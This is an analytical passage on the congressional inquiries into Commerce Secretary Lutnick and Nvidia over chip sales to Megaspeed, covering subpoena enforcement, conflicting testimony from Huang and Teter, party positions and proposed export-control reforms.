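Senator Thom Tillis, a North Carolina Republican, asked for the vote during Jensen Huang's hearing on 3 December, citing Lutnick's change of date. The committee approved his motion by voice vote, with no audible objections. According to Lotz and Pantazi, Scott can now issue a subpoena if Lutnick fails to appear, without going back to the committee. A voice vote doesn't record how each senator voted, so Republicans could let the motion pass without going on record as threatening a member of Trump's cabinet.

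Congress has few good ways to enforce a subpoena against a serving cabinet secretary. If Lutnick ignored one, the full Senate could hold him in contempt, which carries up to a year in prison, and refer the case to the federal prosecutor in Washington. But the prosecutor works for the Justice Department, which has long declined to charge officials when the president claims executive privilege, his right to keep some internal discussions confidential. In 2019 the House held another Commerce Secretary, Wilbur Ross, in contempt over documents about the census, and the Justice Department refused to prosecute him.

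The Senate can also ask a court to enforce a subpoena, but the law that sets out this procedure covers executive officials only if their objection is personal rather than made on the government's behalf. The Senate could in theory have its own officers detain a witness, but it has not done so since the 1930s. Senators would probably get further by blocking the department's nominees or threatening its budget.

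Scott would also have little time, because the new Congress begins on 3 January, 17 days after the hearing, and the Christmas break falls in between.

Now that Lutnick has publicly promised to appear, a bigger risk for the committee is that he does so but won't discuss his conversations with Trump. The authorisation that Lotz and Pantazi describe covers a failure to appear, not a refusal to answer. The most important questions are about those conversations: what Trump approved in May, in August and on 5 November, and whether Lutnick later persuaded him to wait. If Trump claimed privilege over them, the hearing could leave the central dispute unresolved.

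A Republican senator has demanded the letters Commerce sent to Nvidia, which would show what the government told the company about Megaspeed, according to Gioino (2026), in *‘Troubling and potentially telling’*. If they include an "is informed" letter restricting sales to Megaspeed, Lutnick could argue that his department acted quietly while keeping Megaspeed off the public list. If they contain only requests for records, he would find it harder to claim that Commerce was dealing with the problem in another way. Letters to Nvidia alone would not settle whether Commerce acted, because Aivres supplied most of Megaspeed's known hardware.

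### What Jensen Huang and Teter said under oath

Huang spent more than 11 hours with House members on 1 December. The committees released the 253-page transcript three days later and counted 138 statements that he did not recall, according to *House panels release Jensen Huang transcript* (Miller, 2026). Teter gave his interview on 2 December, and the Select Committee on the CCP released the transcript on 7 December.

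The table compares what they said about Nvidia's block on Megaspeed with the joint statement by the Commerce and Justice Departments.

| Question | Huang | Teter | Commerce and Justice |
|---|---|---|---|
| When did Nvidia block Megaspeed? | Could not confirm the date | October 2025 is the only date he is sure of | June 2025 |
| Why? | Did not recall knowing the reason | Megaspeed would not give Nvidia full access to its Malaysian site | No reason given |
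| When did Huang find out? | "Quite a bit later" | "Right away" | No mention |

Teter remembered the conversation as more than a notification. "I told him that we should do it, and he accepted it," he said, according to Inquisitr's *Nvidia general counsel says he told Jensen Huang 'right away'* (2026). Huang said that nobody had asked him, that Megaspeed was by then a small customer, and that nobody at Nvidia knew about his relationship with Alice Huang.

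Huang or Teter may have misremembered. Or Nvidia's staff may have stopped some sales in June and Huang learned of it only later, though Teter did not describe an earlier block. Teter's version is somewhat more believable because it is more specific and is awkward for his own chief executive. But he also has a reason to tell it this way, because Huang had testified that the general counsel had "ultimate control" of export compliance. Teter called compliance a "companywide effort" and did not accept responsibility for the damage to Nvidia's credibility.

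The disagreement matters mainly for Huang's credibility. But Axios reported that Huang and Lutnick met in the summer of 2026, and if Huang had known for months that his own lawyer had cut off Megaspeed, senators can ask Lutnick whether Huang told him.

Teter's reason for the block also weakens Nvidia's assurances about the chips. He said Megaspeed had told Nvidia's staff that they could not open crates because the Malaysian government was inspecting the site. Nvidia had earlier cited an October 2025 visit at which its staff found no evidence of diversion. If Teter meant that visit, its staff could not look inside some of the crates. He acknowledged that Nvidia had not physically checked every chip at Megaspeed and could not rule out small-scale or later diversion.

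The June date is awkward for Commerce because Teter testified that Nvidia had not told the government the block began then and that, as far as he knew, neither department had checked the date with the company. He suggested that officials might have "read it in the reporting". If he is right, the two departments may have taken the date from the press for a statement meant to correct inaccurate press reports. The error would not necessarily undermine the rest of their account, which mostly describes their own work. It would also do little to weaken the argument that a listing was less urgent once Nvidia had stopped selling, because officials began pressing Commerce only that autumn.

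John Moolenaar, the Republican chairman of the Select Committee, asked Teter why Nvidia had stopped selling to a company that was not on the Entity List. Nvidia cut off Megaspeed after one failed inspection, and Commerce took another year to list it. The comparison is uncomfortable for Lutnick, but unlike a company, which can drop a customer for any reason, the government needs specific facts that meet the legal standard.

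Huang was more definite about smuggling in general than about Megaspeed. He told senators, "Regretfully, I do believe that computers are being smuggled with our chips in it," according to Mollman and Feldman. In his written testimony, *Statement of Jensen Huang* (2026), he said he had not believed that Megaspeed was diverting chips to China. He said Nvidia would keep investigating, promised closer cooperation with the government, and described a new tool, Fleet Intelligence, for detecting smuggling.

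Lutnick also testified that the government had never given him a "defensive intelligence briefing" about Alice Huang, meaning a warning that a foreign intelligence service might be targeting him. Several cabinet members had reportedly read such a warning in May. Commerce would not normally deliver one, so the FBI and the intelligence agencies are better placed than Lutnick to explain why he would not have received one.

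Mollman and Feldman reported that a Justice Department official said the department had no evidence of wrongdoing by Nvidia or Huang. EconoTimes' *Lutnick Agrees to Testify Before Senate Banking Committee* (2026) similarly described Nvidia as a witness in the criminal smuggling cases, not their focus. The official's remark is significant because the department is running the Megaspeed investigation, but it does not clear Megaspeed or cover how Commerce handled the case.

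### Views in the two parties

Kennedy, one of Lutnick's most persistent Republican critics, was cautious on NBC on 22 November. "It appears to me, I emphasize appears," he said, that Commerce had allowed China's Communist Party to get round US controls. Faisal (2026) reported in *Kennedy Wants Lutnick and Bessent Under Oath Over Nvidia Chips* that Kennedy left open whether Commerce had done so deliberately or through incompetence. His caution is justified because nobody has publicly traced Megaspeed's missing chips to China, and Commerce may have taken steps it hasn't disclosed.

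He was less careful ten days earlier, when he asked why Lutnick had chosen "to sell advanced chips". Trump approved the licensed sales, which are a separate issue from failing to stop suspected smuggling.

Other Republicans on the committee focused on Nvidia. Katie Britt of Alabama suggested that Huang's mistakes came from arrogance, not naivety. Pete Ricketts of Nebraska questioned Huang's credibility and wanted to subpoena the company's board. Elizabeth Warren, the committee's senior Democrat, and Scott said they were open to subpoenaing the board. Kevin Cramer of North Dakota had said on 12 November that he would support a subpoena for Huang.

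Democrats are more willing to blame the whole administration. At the hearing, Warren said a main question was why the government had let Huang put national security at risk for profit. She has also demanded that Lutnick and Kessler explain why they had not closed loopholes in the controls. Another Democrat, Andy Kim, made the allegation that Teter saw draft export rules.

Richard Blumenthal, a Democratic senator from Connecticut, has gone furthest towards accusing Trump. He wrote to Huang on 7 December asking for records of Nvidia's contributions to the president's new White House ballroom. His investigators say Nvidia committed $5 million in October 2025 and paid another $20 million a few weeks later. Five weeks after the second payment, Trump announced that Nvidia could sell H200s to China. Blumenthal said this had "every hallmark of a pay-to-play scheme", but the timing alone does not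 prove one, and Nvidia had been lobbying for such sales long before it contributed. The letter concerns licensed sales, so it doesn't explain why Commerce left Megaspeed off the Entity List.

The former BIS official Stephen Wilcox told Cameron that Commerce should have blacklisted Megaspeed "the moment an investigation started". That goes too far, because officials open investigations to find out whether the facts justify action, and his rule would blacklist companies because of a tip. He is more convincing when he says that it was unusual for Commerce to resist the Treasury and the Pentagon on such a case, and that Congress should question Kessler and his deputies, who would know whether anyone ever formally proposed listing the company.

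### The House inquiries

The House Foreign Affairs Committee and the Select Committee have run the main House inquiry together, and their senior Democrats took part in the interviews. Rick Crawford, the Republican chairman of the House Intelligence Committee, said in November that he would keep investigating Huang and Nvidia after Huang resigned.

Brian Mast, who chairs the House Foreign Affairs Committee, published chip licence records on 19 November. According to Cameron, BIS had licensed hundreds of thousands of AI chips for sale to companies in China, including Alibaba and Tencent, both of which the Pentagon lists as military companies. Approvals do not always lead to deliveries. Because the records cover sales that Commerce openly permitted, they do not show that it tolerated smuggling, but they make it harder for Lutnick to present himself as strict on China.

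Mast has said Congress also has questions for Kessler. So far the House has released more sworn evidence about Nvidia than about the Commerce Department, which regulates its chip exports. After reading Teter's answers, Mast and Moolenaar called for further investigation and stronger export controls. They objected in particular to Nvidia helping Alibaba and other Chinese companies negotiate the security conditions for buying H200s.

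### Chip controls in the defence bill

Congress was considering stricter chip controls in its annual defence bill as of 3 December, according to The Washington Sun's *Lawmakers Look for Trump's Approval to Move on Stricter AI Chip Export Controls* (2026). Congress passes this bill almost every year, so members often try to attach measures that might not get a vote on their own.

Measures added to the bill can still be dropped before it passes. In 2025 the Senate's version contained the GAIN AI Act, which would have made chipmakers offer advanced chips to American buyers before selling them to China. Nvidia opposed it, and negotiators left it out of the final text. Public anger over Megaspeed may have made such measures easier to pass, but Trump could veto the bill.

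Stricter controls might not prevent another delay like this one, because Commerce already had the power to list Megaspeed. A more direct remedy would be to set deadlines for the chair of the End-User Review Committee to circulate a proposal and for BIS to publish the result. Current regulations set neither. Congress could also require Commerce to report any proposal still waiting after, say, 60 days, so that members would learn of disagreements between departments without relying on leaks.

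### What may change in January

Democrats take control of the Senate in January 2027, and Warren is in line to chair the Banking Committee. As chair, she could choose the witnesses and, with her party's majority, approve subpoenas without Republican votes. Kennedy has said Congress should hear from Bessent, Lutnick and Rubio, "and that's just a start", but he doubted it could do so before this session ends. He strongly suspects Democrats will do so in the next one.

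Rubio would be an especially useful witness because he oversaw the May memo and was reportedly at the 5 November meeting. Warren could also ask for White House records of what Trump approved. Scott has not publicly demanded those records.

The change will not make it much easier to force an answer from the administration. Trump can still claim privilege, and his Justice Department will still decide whether to prosecute anyone for contempt. Most bills will need 60 votes in the Senate and Trump's signature. Republican support has been a large part of the pressure on Lutnick so far, and Warren may find it harder to keep that support if the inquiry moves from Lutnick's conduct to the president's.
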